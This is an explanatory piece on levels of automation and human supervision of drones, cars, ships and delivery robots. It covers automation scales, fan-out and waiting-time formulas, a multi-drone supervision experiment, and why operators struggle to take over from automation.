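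The steps on the scale measure different things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much advice the computer gives, levels 5 and 6 in whether the drone needs the operator's approval or can act unless the operator objects, and levels 7 to 9 only in what the operator is told afterwards. A drone at level 9 may fly the same detour as one at level 7. The scale also doesn't measure how the operator steers. Flying by hand and drawing a route for the autopilot are very different designs, but both are at level 1 because the operator makes the whole decision about the patch.

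### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) was meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages that roughly follow the way a person handles information. The first is acquiring information by sensing and recording, such as keeping a camera on the pipe. The second is combining the data and working out what they show. The third is choosing between possible actions, and the fourth is carrying out the choice. A computer can do none, some or all of the work at each stage. The ten-level scale mostly describes the third stage, choosing an action.

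The pipeline drone that needs consent for detours but avoids wires by itself has a different profile for each of these tasks.

| Stage | Dark patch | Overhead wire |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | High: the camera follows the pipe automatically | High: a laser scanner sweeps the air ahead |
| Analysing | Low: software marks dark areas, and a person judges whether they are oil | High: software works out whether the route meets the wire |
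| Deciding | Medium: software proposes a detour, and the operator approves it | High: software picks a way round |
| Acting | High: the autopilot flies the detour | High: the autopilot flies round the wire |

If the operator also talks to air traffic control by radio, that task is manual at all four stages. Shively (2017), in *Autonomy and Automation*, a working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), says that labelling the whole aircraft either manual or automated is "imprecise and misleading". Automation also varies by phase of flight, because many pilots let the aircraft follow waypoints in cruise but take off and land manually. Shively therefore wanted ICAO to describe automation by system, task and context.

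Averaging the stages into one number would hide the differences that matter most to an operator. Suppose two other drones inspect the same pipe, and each stage scores 0 if it is manual, 1 if partly automated and 2 if fully automated. Drone A aims its own camera and identifies leaks, but a pilot decides where it goes and steers it, so it scores 2, 2, 0, 0. Drone B plans and flies its own route while a person aims the camera and looks for leaks, so it scores 0, 0, 2, 2. Both average 1, but if the link fails, drone A loses its pilot, while drone B can keep flying with its camera stuck at the last angle. They also need people with different skills, since drone A's operator must be able to fly and drone B's must be able to recognise oil. The average isn't valid either, because nobody has shown that the step from 0 to 1 is the same size as the step from 1 to 2.

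### Degree of automation

Researchers who compare experiments still need some way to say that one system is more automated than another. Degree of automation is an ordinal measure for this purpose, which means that it puts systems in order without stating how far apart they are. It rests on three rules, each of which assumes that everything else is equal:

- a higher level at the same stage is more automation;
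- the same level at a later stage is more automation;
- a higher level combined with more automated stages is more automation.

The rule about later stages reflects common practice, because designs that automate decisions have usually also automated the sensing and analysis that come before them. Drone B lacks this earlier automation but still ranks above drone A, because it has the same level of automation applied to later stages.

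The rules do not rank two systems when one has a higher level at an earlier stage and the other has a lower level at a later stage. Suppose drone B loses some abilities, so it only suggests a route and needs help to fly it. It then scores 0, 0, 1, 1, against 2, 2, 0, 0 for drone A. If levels count equally at every stage, drone A leads 4 to 2. If levels of deciding and acting count three times as much as levels of sensing and analysing, drone B leads 6 to 4. The ranking depends on the weights, and no experiment has established what they should be.

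This gap has done little harm in research so far. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues used degree of automation to combine 18 experiments, as they describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). The combined results suggested that more automation helps in routine work and hurts when the automation fails. None of the 18 experiments compared two systems that the rules cannot rank. A designer may easily have to choose between two such systems, because software that recognises leaks and software that plans routes are separate products, and a limited budget may cover only one.

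### Scales for cars, drones and ships

The standards body SAE International publishes J3016, the best-known scale for road vehicles. At level 0 a person does all the sustained driving. A level 1 system steers or controls speed, and a level 2 system does both while the driver watches the road. From level 3 up, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it is designed for. At level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request, but a level 4 system can bring the car to safety unaided. Level 5 is the same as level 4 but with no restrictions on the domain. A shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace and a robotaxi that covers a whole city can therefore both be at level 4.

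JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities that drafts common recommendations for drones, published its own scale in 2023. The scale applies to one function at a time, such as navigation or avoiding other aircraft, rather than to the whole drone. At level 0 a person performs the function. The machine supports the person at level 1 and contributes more at level 2. At level 3 the machine performs the function and a person monitors it. At level 4 the person no longer has to monitor, because the machine raises an alert when something is wrong. JARUS calls this "manage by exception", but it differs from the veto arrangement of the same name, in which the operator has to notice a bad decision without an alarm. At level 5 a person cannot intervene in real time.

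The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defined four degrees of autonomy in 2018 for a review of its rules. A degree one ship has automated processes and a crew on board to run it. People at another location control a degree two ship, but a crew on board can take over. People also control a degree three ship from another location, with no crew on board. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes the decisions itself.

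The table shows where the same four arrangements fall on each scale when nobody is on board.

| Arrangement | SAE level (car) | JARUS level (steering a drone) | IMO degree (ship) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distant person steers by hand | 0 | 0 | Three |
| A computer steers while a distant person watches constantly | 2 | 3 | Three |
| A computer steers and calls a distant person when it has a problem | 3, or 4 if it can reach safety unaided | 4 | Three or four |
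| A computer steers and nobody can intervene | 4, or 5 if it works everywhere | 5 | Four |

Unlike the other scales, the maritime degrees combine two questions, where the crew is and who decides. Going from degree two to degree three takes the crew off the ship but leaves the decisions with the same people ashore, while going from degree three to degree four changes who decides. As a result, a higher degree can mean less automation. A ship whose computer plans the route and avoids traffic while officers stand by on the bridge belongs in degree one, but an uncrewed ship that someone ashore steers with a joystick belongs in degree three. The IMO stated that the degrees were not a hierarchy and that one ship could use several of them on a single voyage, but they are easy to read as a ranking because they are numbered from one to four.

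SAE's scale has a different problem, which is that its levels don't show whether a car depends on a data link, although delay and lost links cause many of the hazards of driving one that does. The levels divide the work between a driving system and a driver, who in the early editions was assumed to be in the driver's seat. Later editions name roles for people at a distance, such as the remote driver, but add no level for them and don't count remote driving as automation. If Vay's staff steer and brake an empty car entirely by hand, that car is at level 0, the same as a car with no automation and its owner at the wheel. A robotaxi that receives remote assistance stays at level 4, because it still controls its own motion.

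The standard also leaves out some automation. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, note that SAE's 2016 edition excluded automatic emergency braking and some lane-keeping aids, even though these systems take over speed and steering, the tasks its levels concern. The order of the levels can also mislead by suggesting that every vehicle should move up them. An essay in Technology and Society objects that a one-directional scheme is a poor roadmap if it leaves open whether the destination is desirable.

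### When the pilot cannot intervene

Defining the highest level of autonomy by whether a person can intervene causes problems. ICAO's manual on remotely piloted aircraft described an autonomous operation as one without pilot intervention and excluded autonomous aircraft from its scope. Shively pointed out that an aircraft that has lost its control link also flies without pilot intervention, so the manual had accidentally excluded an emergency that six of its chapters discuss.

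Shively proposed considering whether the pilot can intervene separately from whether the software is deterministic, meaning that it follows preset rules and always gives the same output for the same inputs. Deterministic software always counts as automation, even after the link is lost. Software whose behaviour the designers cannot reliably predict counts as "human/autonomy teaming" if the pilot can intervene and as autonomy otherwise. The pipeline drone that climbs and flies home when its link fails is therefore automated, which agrees with the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance.

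The leak detector is harder to classify. If it is a trained neural network that doesn't change in flight, it always gives the same answer for exactly the same picture, so it is repeatable. But it isn't predictable, because its designers can't tell in advance how it will classify a stain unlike any in its training data. Shively treated repeatability and predictability as one property in 2017, but much of the software that now recognises objects for vehicles is repeatable without being predictable.

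All of these classifications also require inside knowledge of the design. Someone who sees a drone swerve round a wire can't tell whether a pilot or a computer steered it. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) found no existing measure that estimates a system's level of autonomy from its behaviour alone, and outlines one. One proposed use is defence against hostile drones, where the defender would want to know whether jamming the control link is likely to work.

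### Do levels help designers?

David Kaber, an industrial engineer who helped develop an influential set of levels in the 1990s, reopened this question in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. He wanted to keep levels but improve them. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some criticisms Kaber acknowledged, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. The drone profile has this weakness. It records that the operator approves detours, but if the drone hits a tree on an approved detour, the profile doesn't show whether the operator could have seen the tree.

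A more basic objection is that autonomy isn't one quantity. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), a response to a report on military autonomy by the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board, distinguishes at least two qualities. Self-sufficiency means that a machine can manage without help, while self-directedness means that nobody else controls what it does. A drone that recharges at its dock and flies the same fixed route for months is highly self-sufficient but has little self-directedness. A drone that chooses what to inspect but needs a person to change its battery every half hour is highly self-directed but not very self-sufficient.

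This distinction explains why European definitions of an autonomous drone conflict. EASA's description, a drone that can cope with unforeseen emergencies, is about self-sufficiency, while the regulation's test of whether the pilot can intervene is about self-directedness. The distinction also shows a limit of the four-stage profile, which records who does each part of the job but not how well. A drone that does everything itself has the same profile whether or not it can avoid obstacles.

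Jamieson and Skraaning ask whether researchers should consider rejecting levels altogether. Part of their case is that people who tried to use levels gave them up. In 2013, a working group reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration that several airlines had defined strict levels of cockpit automation for their pilots. Experience showed that these levels "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist", because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately. The airlines then let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. Oil-drilling engineers came to a similar view. When a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked at a 2014 workshop whether anyone had found levels useful in designing automated drilling, nobody had.

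The pipeline drone example supports the airlines' complaint. If its operator can separately switch on height holding, route following, wire avoidance and leak detection, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. A ladder that adds one feature at a time has only five rungs, so it leaves out 11 of them. A profile for each task can describe all 16, but Jamieson and Skraaning warn that adding more hierarchies leads to a separate description of every case, with no general prediction for a designer to use. Even with three levels at each of the four stages, each task has 81 possible profiles.

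A profile doesn't cover some design questions. While working on highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning had to ask whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that relays information for the others, and which crew members should deal with them. They found no useful guidance in research on levels of automation. The team designing the pipeline drone would face the same choice if the leak detector, the battery manager and the wire-avoidance system each sent messages to one operator.

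Researchers disagree most about whether levels can predict how people perform. Jamieson and Skraaning observed that only four of the 18 experiments that Wickens and colleagues combined included anyone other than students, and that these four showed no consistent pattern. In their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear plant simulator with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although the earlier work predicted it would fall, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

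Wickens and colleagues accept that the field needs experiments with real operators, but they dispute that this one tested their prediction. The automation guided crews through a procedure and never failed, while a valve in the plant did. For the pipeline drone, this would be like stopping a motor to judge the effect of a faulty leak detector. They also object that the awareness measure covered which readings mattered and not what the readings were, that there was no measure of routine performance, and that the crews' own ratings did point in the predicted direction. Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). The objection about the valve is strong, because testing a prediction about failed automation requires automation that fails. But it only removes evidence against the prediction, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call it an open question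 whether the prediction holds for trained professionals.

The defenders of levels want to add detail. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that both simplifying and elaborating the model of degree of automation can answer some of Kaber's concerns. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, proposes descriptive levels, each of which would state the expected performance, workload and situation awareness in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. For the pipeline drone, the entry for consent might give the time operators take to answer a proposal and the share of bad proposals they approve, which could help a designer much more than the number 5 does.

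Such figures are hard to get. Kaber suggests using data from earlier systems or from benchmarks, which a company may have by its third pipeline drone but not for its first. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone will ever collect enough data, and cite a researcher who predicted the same in 1985. Dividing autonomy into more levels makes the shortage worse, because each level needs its own measurements.

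Kaber also summarises two contributions to the special issue that suggest a more modest role for levels. Cummings considered them useful for classifying systems but not for designing them. Naikar argued that they describe who does each task but not who else could do it. Naikar's point matters when part of the pipeline drone breaks. The drone's profile shows that software detects wires, but not whether the operator could also see them in the video if the laser scanner failed. A profile could include this by listing, for each stage, who does the work now and who could take it over.

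Kaber would use levels mainly at the start of a project, to identify workable divisions of labour, and again in detailed design. For testing prototypes, Kaber recommends methods that study how people and machines depend on each other in practice. By then the drone's designers can watch how operators respond to real proposals instead of guessing their behaviour from a level.

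## How many vehicles can one person supervise, and does more autonomy help?

A profile of the pipeline drone shows who does each part of its work, but not how many such drones one operator could supervise, which has a large effect on what a fleet costs to run. In 2005 a single Predator had three people at the controls and many more in support, according to *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005). The US military wanted one person to be able to supervise several aircraft instead. A vehicle that steers itself needs less attention, so more autonomy ought to make this possible. In experiments it has sometimes helped, but it has also given operators extra work.

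### Fan-out and waiting time

Fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can handle, depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle performs acceptably unattended. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to understand the problem, solve it and instruct the vehicle. After the operator finishes with one vehicle, NT seconds pass before it needs help again. Every other vehicle takes IT seconds, so the operator can help NT/IT of them in the meantime. Adding the first vehicle gives

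fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and other researchers proposed this formula for robots on the ground. If each pipeline drone flies acceptably for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, the fan-out is 120/20 + 1 = 7. Helping seven drones takes up the whole 140-second cycle, so the operator never gets a break. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that interactions should take up no more than 70% of the operating time. Four drones would take 80 of the 140 seconds, or 57%, and five would take 100, or 71%, so this rule allows only four.

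The formula also assumes that help arrives as soon as a vehicle needs it. To correct this, Mitchell and colleagues add waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

If each drone waits 40 seconds for help, the fan-out falls from 7 to 120/(20 + 40) + 1 = 3.

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. It also waits during the interaction, while the operator works out what to do. Interaction time already includes that wait, so the full version of the formula subtracts it. If a drone needs help for 55 seconds and the operator spends 15 of those seconds working on it, the wait time (WT) is 40 seconds.

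This is a rough guide because it treats all waiting as lost operator time, even though the operator may be helping one drone while another waits. It still shows how waiting can cancel the benefit of better software.

| Change to the drones | Fan-out with no waiting | Fan-out with 40 seconds of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None (NT 120, IT 20) | 7 | 3 |
| They run twice as long unattended (NT 240) | 13 | 5 |
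| They need half as much help each time (IT 10) | 13 | 3.4 |

Halving the interaction time nearly doubles the fan-out if nobody waits. With 40 seconds of waiting, it adds less than half a drone.

Operators spend part of the interaction time switching between vehicles, because they have to recall where the next vehicle is and what it was doing. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes an attempt to make this easier. One display cut straight from the first drone's camera to the second's. Two others rose to a computer-generated view from about 12,000 feet, then descended into the second camera's picture. This transition took several seconds, but it helped people decide where to point the second camera. The results favoured letting the operator move the overhead view before descending.

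Fan-out also varies greatly with the job. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a US Army review by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), reports an experiment in which operators redirected missiles in flight and could manage 16 before their performance fell. The review compares this with a limit of 17 aircraft for air traffic controllers. Mitchell and colleagues, citing the same two experimenters, put the number of missiles at up to 12. The missiles steer themselves and never have to land, and the controllers' aircraft have pilots on board, so neither job involves flying the vehicles. Operators can manage fewer vehicles as they do more of the control by hand.

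### Four drones with four kinds of support

Mitchell and colleagues ran their experiment at MIT for Boeing. They recruited 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees, and gave them 90 to 120 minutes of training. Each person supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy air-defence targets at set times. The drones flew themselves, but the participants had to change the routes when orders changed or a drone failed.

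Everyone completed two 30-minute sessions with 19 targets each. One session had seven events that required replanning, and the other had 13, some less than a minute apart. The simulation ran about four times faster than a real mission.

Three people used each of four kinds of decision support. The levels in the table are those of Sheridan and Verplank.

| Support | Level | What the computer did |
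|---|---|---|
| Table | 1 | Listed arrival times and deadlines for each drone |
| Timeline | 2 | Drew the same information as coloured bars, up to 15 minutes ahead |
| Collaborative | 4 | Added a forecast of busy periods and suggested targets to postpone |
| Management by exception | 6 | Armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed it, with up to 30 seconds' notice |

Participants earned points for destroying the right targets and photographing the results, and lost points for mistakes such as letting a drone come under fire. Management by exception had the best score and the collaborative support the worst. The difference between these two was significant in the session with heavy replanning. Neither the table nor the timeline differed significantly from management by exception, and in the lighter session no kind of support did clearly better or worse than the others. The overall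 effect of the kind of support was marginal (p = 0.076; the usual threshold is 0.05). With three people in each group, one unusually good or bad participant could change the ranking.

Management by exception also had the shortest total waiting time, but it freed less attention than expected. Participants using it took about as long to answer questions in a chat window as those using the table, who had to arm and fire every weapon themselves. Those using the timeline answered faster than those using the table. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that participants with management by exception had to concentrate harder to follow actions they weren't carrying out. This fits Olson and Wuennenberg's suspicion that a right of veto may be more demanding than it looks.

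Although the plain timeline scored lower, Mitchell and colleagues thought it probably offered the best balance of benefits and drawbacks, because it had no major weakness.

### Why the workload forecast backfired

The collaborative support searched for periods when several drones would be arming, firing or photographing at once. It highlighted these periods by dimming the rest of the timeline and suggested a target to postpone. To follow the suggestion, the participant had to ask a simulated commander for a later deadline. The probability of approval was 1 − e^(−*t*/450), where *t* is the seconds left before the deadline. This gives 86% with fifteen minutes left, 49% with five and 12% with one. Participants knew only that they should ask early.

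Many operators kept asking until the last moment. Each answer took five seconds, and they could make no other request while they waited. If each request had an independent chance of success, an operator who asked every five seconds throughout the last minute would succeed slightly more than half the time, but would use up a minute in which the other three drones might need attention.

An approved request could also cause trouble, because postponing one target delayed the drone's arrival at the next. The computer's suggestions sometimes removed one busy period by creating another. Participants with the table mostly dealt with the next deadline, whereas those with the forecast tried to smooth out all four schedules far into the future. This was a large planning problem, and they took it on when they had the least time for it. They also watched the timeline and neglected the map, so some drones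 flew through defended areas or circled the wrong target.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to their design, which did not limit the number of busy periods it highlighted or show how uncertain the forecasts were. But the result is consistent with another MIT experiment. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2013), software prompted an operator to consider new plans for a mixed group of vehicles. More frequent prompts raised the operator's workload and worsened overall system performance.

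Showing the future isn't harmful in itself. Ruff and Calhoun describe a simulation in which people supervising several drones did better with a timeline than without one on all 12 types of task, and significantly better on eight. The timeline also shortened the interaction by letting them assign a mission or send a drone home from the same window.

### Drones that waited unnoticed

The MIT experiment also measured why drones waited. The last column gives the correlation between each kind of waiting and the participant's score. A correlation of −1 would mean that the score always fell in exact proportion to the wait.

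| Reason for the wait | Light replanning | Heavy replanning | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator had not noticed the need | 63% | 72% | −0.89 |
| The operator was busy with another drone | 5% | 11% | −0.59 |
| The operator was working on this drone | 32% | 17% | −0.26 |

At both workloads, vehicles waited mostly because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed attention, and this kind of waiting had by far the strongest link with poor scores. Some of that link arose because each missed target both lowered the score and automatically added 30 seconds of waiting. The harder session also lengthened waits and lowered scores.

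Mitchell and colleagues counted a wait as unnoticed unless the operator was working on the drone or turned to it soon after finishing with another, so a wait could count as unnoticed even if the operator had deliberately given up on the drone. One overloaded participant became confused about a drone's route and left it circling for more than seven minutes. The drone missed its last three targets, but the participant kept two of the others close to their planned routes. Another participant tried to keep all four drones going and did badly with all of them, then did much better with three after giving up on hitting targets with the fourth.

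Mitchell and colleagues conclude that there is a clear upper limit to how many vehicles one person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles are, because nobody can stay aware of everything. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure such a limit, since everyone supervised four drones. Participants with management by exception had the shortest unnoticed waits, although the overall effect of autonomy level on these waits was not significant. More autonomy might therefore raise the limit by leaving fewer events to notice, and better alarms and more practice might also raise it.

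The evidence on serious errors is weaker still. Participants sometimes struck a target after new orders had withdrawn it. Mitchell and colleagues write in their summary that management by exception led to more of these wrongful strikes, but in their discussion they identify the table as the worst of the four levels. There were eight such strikes in roughly 60 opportunities, with no significant difference between the levels (p = 0.878). The only reliable pattern was that seven of the eight happened under heavy replanning.

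### Approval, veto and the cost of checking

In earlier experiments, published in 2002, Heath Ruff and colleagues, working with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, asked people to supervise one, two or four simulated drones manually, by consent or by exception. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, management by consent produced the best performance and situation awareness, though not always the lowest workload. Performance under manual control dropped sharply as the number of drones rose.

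Two years later, Ruff and colleagues again compared management by consent with management by exception, using two and four drones, and found no significant difference. When the computer announced an action, participants usually took it themselves before the time ran out. In practice, this turned management by exception back into management by consent, which may explain the result. In a follow-up with four drones, they shortened the time for a veto. Workload rose and performance fell, but exception still did no worse than consent overall.

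These results conflict less with the MIT experiment than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues liken their collaborative support to consent, but under consent the operator only has to approve each action. With the collaborative support, participants still had to negotiate each proposed schedule change, then arm and fire by hand. The experiment left out level 5, which is consent, because it seemed too similar to the neighbouring levels. It therefore gives a reason to avoid that forecast, but hardly any evidence against asking for approval.

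Approving the software's decisions takes time, because the operator has to check them. Gloria Calhoun and colleagues, also at the Air Force Research Laboratory, tested this with a routing task for one or three drones at three levels of automation. Ruff and Calhoun report that people took longer at the high level, because they knew the software made mistakes and so checked its routes. In the pipeline example, if checking lengthened each interaction from 20 to 30 seconds, the fan-out would fall from 7 to 5, even without any waiting. Software increases the number of drones a person can manage only if it is reliable enough to trust or its work is quick enough to check.

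In later experiments in the series, people did two linked jobs, first dividing new photography tasks among the drones and then changing the routes to match. Each job had either low or high automation. People finished both jobs faster when the levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. A follow-up with a heavier workload produced the same pattern, and some participants acted as though the automation was in a different setting from its actual one. Designs that set the level separately for each task, such as the pipeline drone, may therefore confuse someone who has to do the tasks one after another, even if each level suits its own task.

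The follow-up also showed that checking can lapse. At the high level of automation, participants missed a routing error after a run of correct routes. When the router was unreliable, people did better with less automation because they were already working on the route. This agrees with the combined experiments on degree of automation, which suggested that more automation helps until it fails.

### Current trials and services

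Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing an air taxi that carries passengers without a pilot. It considers having one supervisor for every three aircraft essential to an affordable service, according to the trade publication AIN (2026). *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that NASA is studying remote supervision as one possible response to rising cargo demand, operating costs and a limited supply of pilots.

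Wisk (2026) announced in July that it had tested the ratio with NASA in a simulation. Engineers connected the company's laboratory in California to NASA's full-scale replica of an airport control tower. The simulated aircraft flew set routes between two airfields in the San Francisco Bay Area, among conventional traffic. Supervisors spoke with air traffic controllers, who used their existing tools and procedures. The scenarios included normal flights and emergencies, and the researchers measured response times, delays, situation awareness and workload.

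Wisk calls the outcome evidence that the ratio is feasible, but the announcement gives no results for any of these measures. It also doesn't compare three aircraft with one or two, so it doesn't show how much capacity the supervisors had left or how long an aircraft in difficulty had to wait. The test was still more realistic than most laboratory experiments, because controllers could interrupt a supervisor at any time. The data should inform future rules from the Federal Aviation Administration, whose current regulations are restrictive, according to the magazine Flying.

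The number of cars one person can supervise may not apply to aircraft. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, asked 18 people to watch a simulated self-driving car and drone for hazards. Up to three other vehicles converged on the one they were watching. Participants used screens, a vest that vibrated on the side the hazard came from, or both. They reported lower awareness and higher workload with the drone than with the car. Hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights around the drone, but from only eight positions on one level around the car, so the difference may reflect the number of directions to watch more than the type of vehicle.

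Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone, without a higher workload. This was true even when the screens were off. That result calls for caution because people rated their own awareness after each trial, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such ratings follow confidence more closely than knowledge. Someone who feels a clear tap on the left may feel well informed without knowing what is there.

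In each trial, the operator supervised only one vehicle, so the experiment didn't measure fan-out. In the air, the hazards were other drones that started about 50 metres away and approached at 15 metres a second, so the first could arrive in 3.3 seconds. An operator in the middle of a 20-second interaction with another vehicle could not help. Neglect time doesn't account for hazards like this, which a vehicle has to deal with on its own however long it usually runs unattended.

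Delivery robots already work at much higher ratios of vehicles to supervisors. Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery service Baemin, has operated pavement robots in Seoul's Gangnam district since February 2025. The fleet has grown from four robots to more than 20, which together cover over 7,000 kilometres a month. They travel 99.2% of that distance without human intervention, according to a company figure reported in *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* (Lim, 2026).

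The 99.2% figure is a share of distance. The summary of Lee (2026) describes it correctly, but the headline, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, presents it as a share of journeys. If every journey were two kilometres long and a person steered for 16 metres of each, the robots would cover 99.2% of the distance alone but complete no journey without help. At 7,000 kilometres a month, the remaining 0.8% is 56 kilometres, which could be 560 interventions of 100 metres or 5,600 of 10 metres. Those would mean very different amounts of work for an operator.

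*A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026), which draws on the Korea Times, gives more useful figures. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original number, and one operator can now supervise more than 20 robots, up from two or three. The fan-out formula explains much of this rise. If three robots were the limit at first, NT/IT was 2. Making the neglect time eight times longer raises that ratio to 16 and the fan-out to 17. The rest of the rise may come from shorter interventions, or from operators having had time to spare at the start. Rojas also reports that Serve Robotics, an American company with more than 2,000 robots, has cut interventions by a third with new software. Without the original number of interventions, we cannot work out from this how many robots one person can handle.

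The robots in Seoul are good evidence that more autonomy can raise fan-out in everyday service, but weak evidence about aircraft, because a slow robot can usually stop on the pavement until somebody is free.

### When several vehicles need help at once

An operator can have plenty of time on average and still be too busy at the wrong moment. Suppose each of 20 delivery robots needs 30 seconds of help every 20 minutes, or 2.5% of the time. Together they need 20 × 0.025 = 0.5 of an operator, so one person is busy about half the time. If the robots get into difficulty independently, the share of the time when two or more need help at once is

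1 − 0.975²⁰ − 20 × 0.025 × 0.975¹⁹ ≈ 0.09.

That is 9% of the time, or about 75 minutes in a 14-hour day. The real share would be somewhat higher, because a robot that waits in a queue needs help for longer.

Vehicles in the same place often get into trouble at the same time. A sudden downpour, a closed street or a network fault could stop all 20 robots within a minute. The operator would need ten minutes to help them all, and the last robot would wait nine and a half. Ten minutes is only about 1% of the day, so the incident would barely affect the operator's average workload. A company can share its operators among several cities, as robotaxi companies can with their remote assistants, so somebody is usually free. This works well when problems are independent, but when a storm stops a whole fleet, it helps only if enough operators elsewhere are free and know the local streets.

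The way a vehicle asks for help matters most during such a rush. Interactions should stay short if the vehicle proposes paths and the operator picks one, which was the easiest method in the experiment by Colley and colleagues. Software could also put the most urgent request first, which would help because most of the waiting at MIT came from operators not noticing that a vehicle needed them.

Autonomy also helps if it lets the vehicle wait safely. A four-rotor drone inspecting a pipeline can hover until its battery runs low, then land. An air taxi can circle or divert, but it has passengers on board and limited energy. If bad weather closes the destination of all three of a supervisor's aircraft, each needs a new plan before its energy reserve runs out. If each plan takes the supervisor four minutes, the third aircraft waits twelve minutes for its plan. Three aircraft are too many for one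 supervisor if any of them can't safely wait that long, even if the supervisor has little to do on a normal day.

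## Why does more autonomy leave the operator less able to take over?

A supervisor who has little to do in normal operation may be poorly prepared for an emergency. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic explanation, drawing on process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who see the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of how the system behaves and an up-to-date picture of its state. People acquire all three mainly by running the system themselves, which they do less once it is automated.

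### From less work to a sudden demand

Suppose a pilot has flown the pipeline drone by hand for two years, and the company then installs software that follows the route and avoids obstacles. The pilot becomes a supervisor who can veto a manoeuvre and has to land the drone by hand if the software fails.

A supervisor has less to do than a pilot who steers, and looks at the picture less often because no steering corrections depend on it. Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the supervisor to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the supervisor keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

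A supervisor who checks the drone less often has older information about the flight. If the supervisor checks once a minute, the latest check is 30 seconds old on average, and at 10 metres per second the drone has flown 300 metres since then. A quick look updates the drone's position but not everything else a pilot would know when flying manually. According to Bainbridge, people in manual control carry predictions and decisions in their heads more than raw readings. A drone pilot might predict, for example, that the headwind will leave just enough battery for the last two kilometres. Such knowledge takes time to build up. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and a small drone's whole flight may last no longer than that.

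Reliable software also gives the supervisor a good reason to check less. Suppose it plans one bad detour in 1,000, and each check takes ten seconds. A supervisor who checks every detour spends 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, to catch one mistake. Skipping the checks seems sensible, but the supervisor then misses the bad detour. Even a diligent supervisor may be unable to check properly. Bainbridge points out that companies install automation because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to judge whether it is doing the job well.

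*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two earlier experiments in which a computer diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. When it gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one experiment and 75% in the other. Most of those who followed it had not checked all the readings that would have exposed the mistake, and people who had never seen the software fail in training were more likely to skip these checks. In their own work, Manzey and colleagues found signs that some people who looked at contradictory readings dismissed them, while others did not take them in.

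The pilot's manual skill also fades. An experienced operator changes an industrial plant's output smoothly with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that someone who has only monitored for a long time may become a beginner again, because unused skills deteriorate, especially the judgement of how strongly to act and when. Over a delayed link, correcting too strongly makes a vehicle swing from side to side. A practised operator can feel how much correction is too much, but one who is out of practice may exceed that limit and then can't tell whether the odd response comes from a vehicle fault or their own steering.

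Operators may know they need to practice manual control. Bainbridge describes a plant where the operators switched to it on the night shift unless managers were present. There was also concern that the first automated plants relied on supervisors who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation would not have this experience. Similarly, the pipeline company's next supervisor may never have flown a drone without the software.

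Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the supervisor may have to take over suddenly and late. If one of the drone's motors weakens, the autopilot drives it harder and the drone stays level. The supervisor sees a normal flight until the motor reaches its limit and the drone tips over. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously and to report unusual changes early. Something is already wrong by the time the supervisor takes over, so the job calls for more skill than usual and a lighter workload. But the supervisor has had less practice than before and has several urgent things to do at once.

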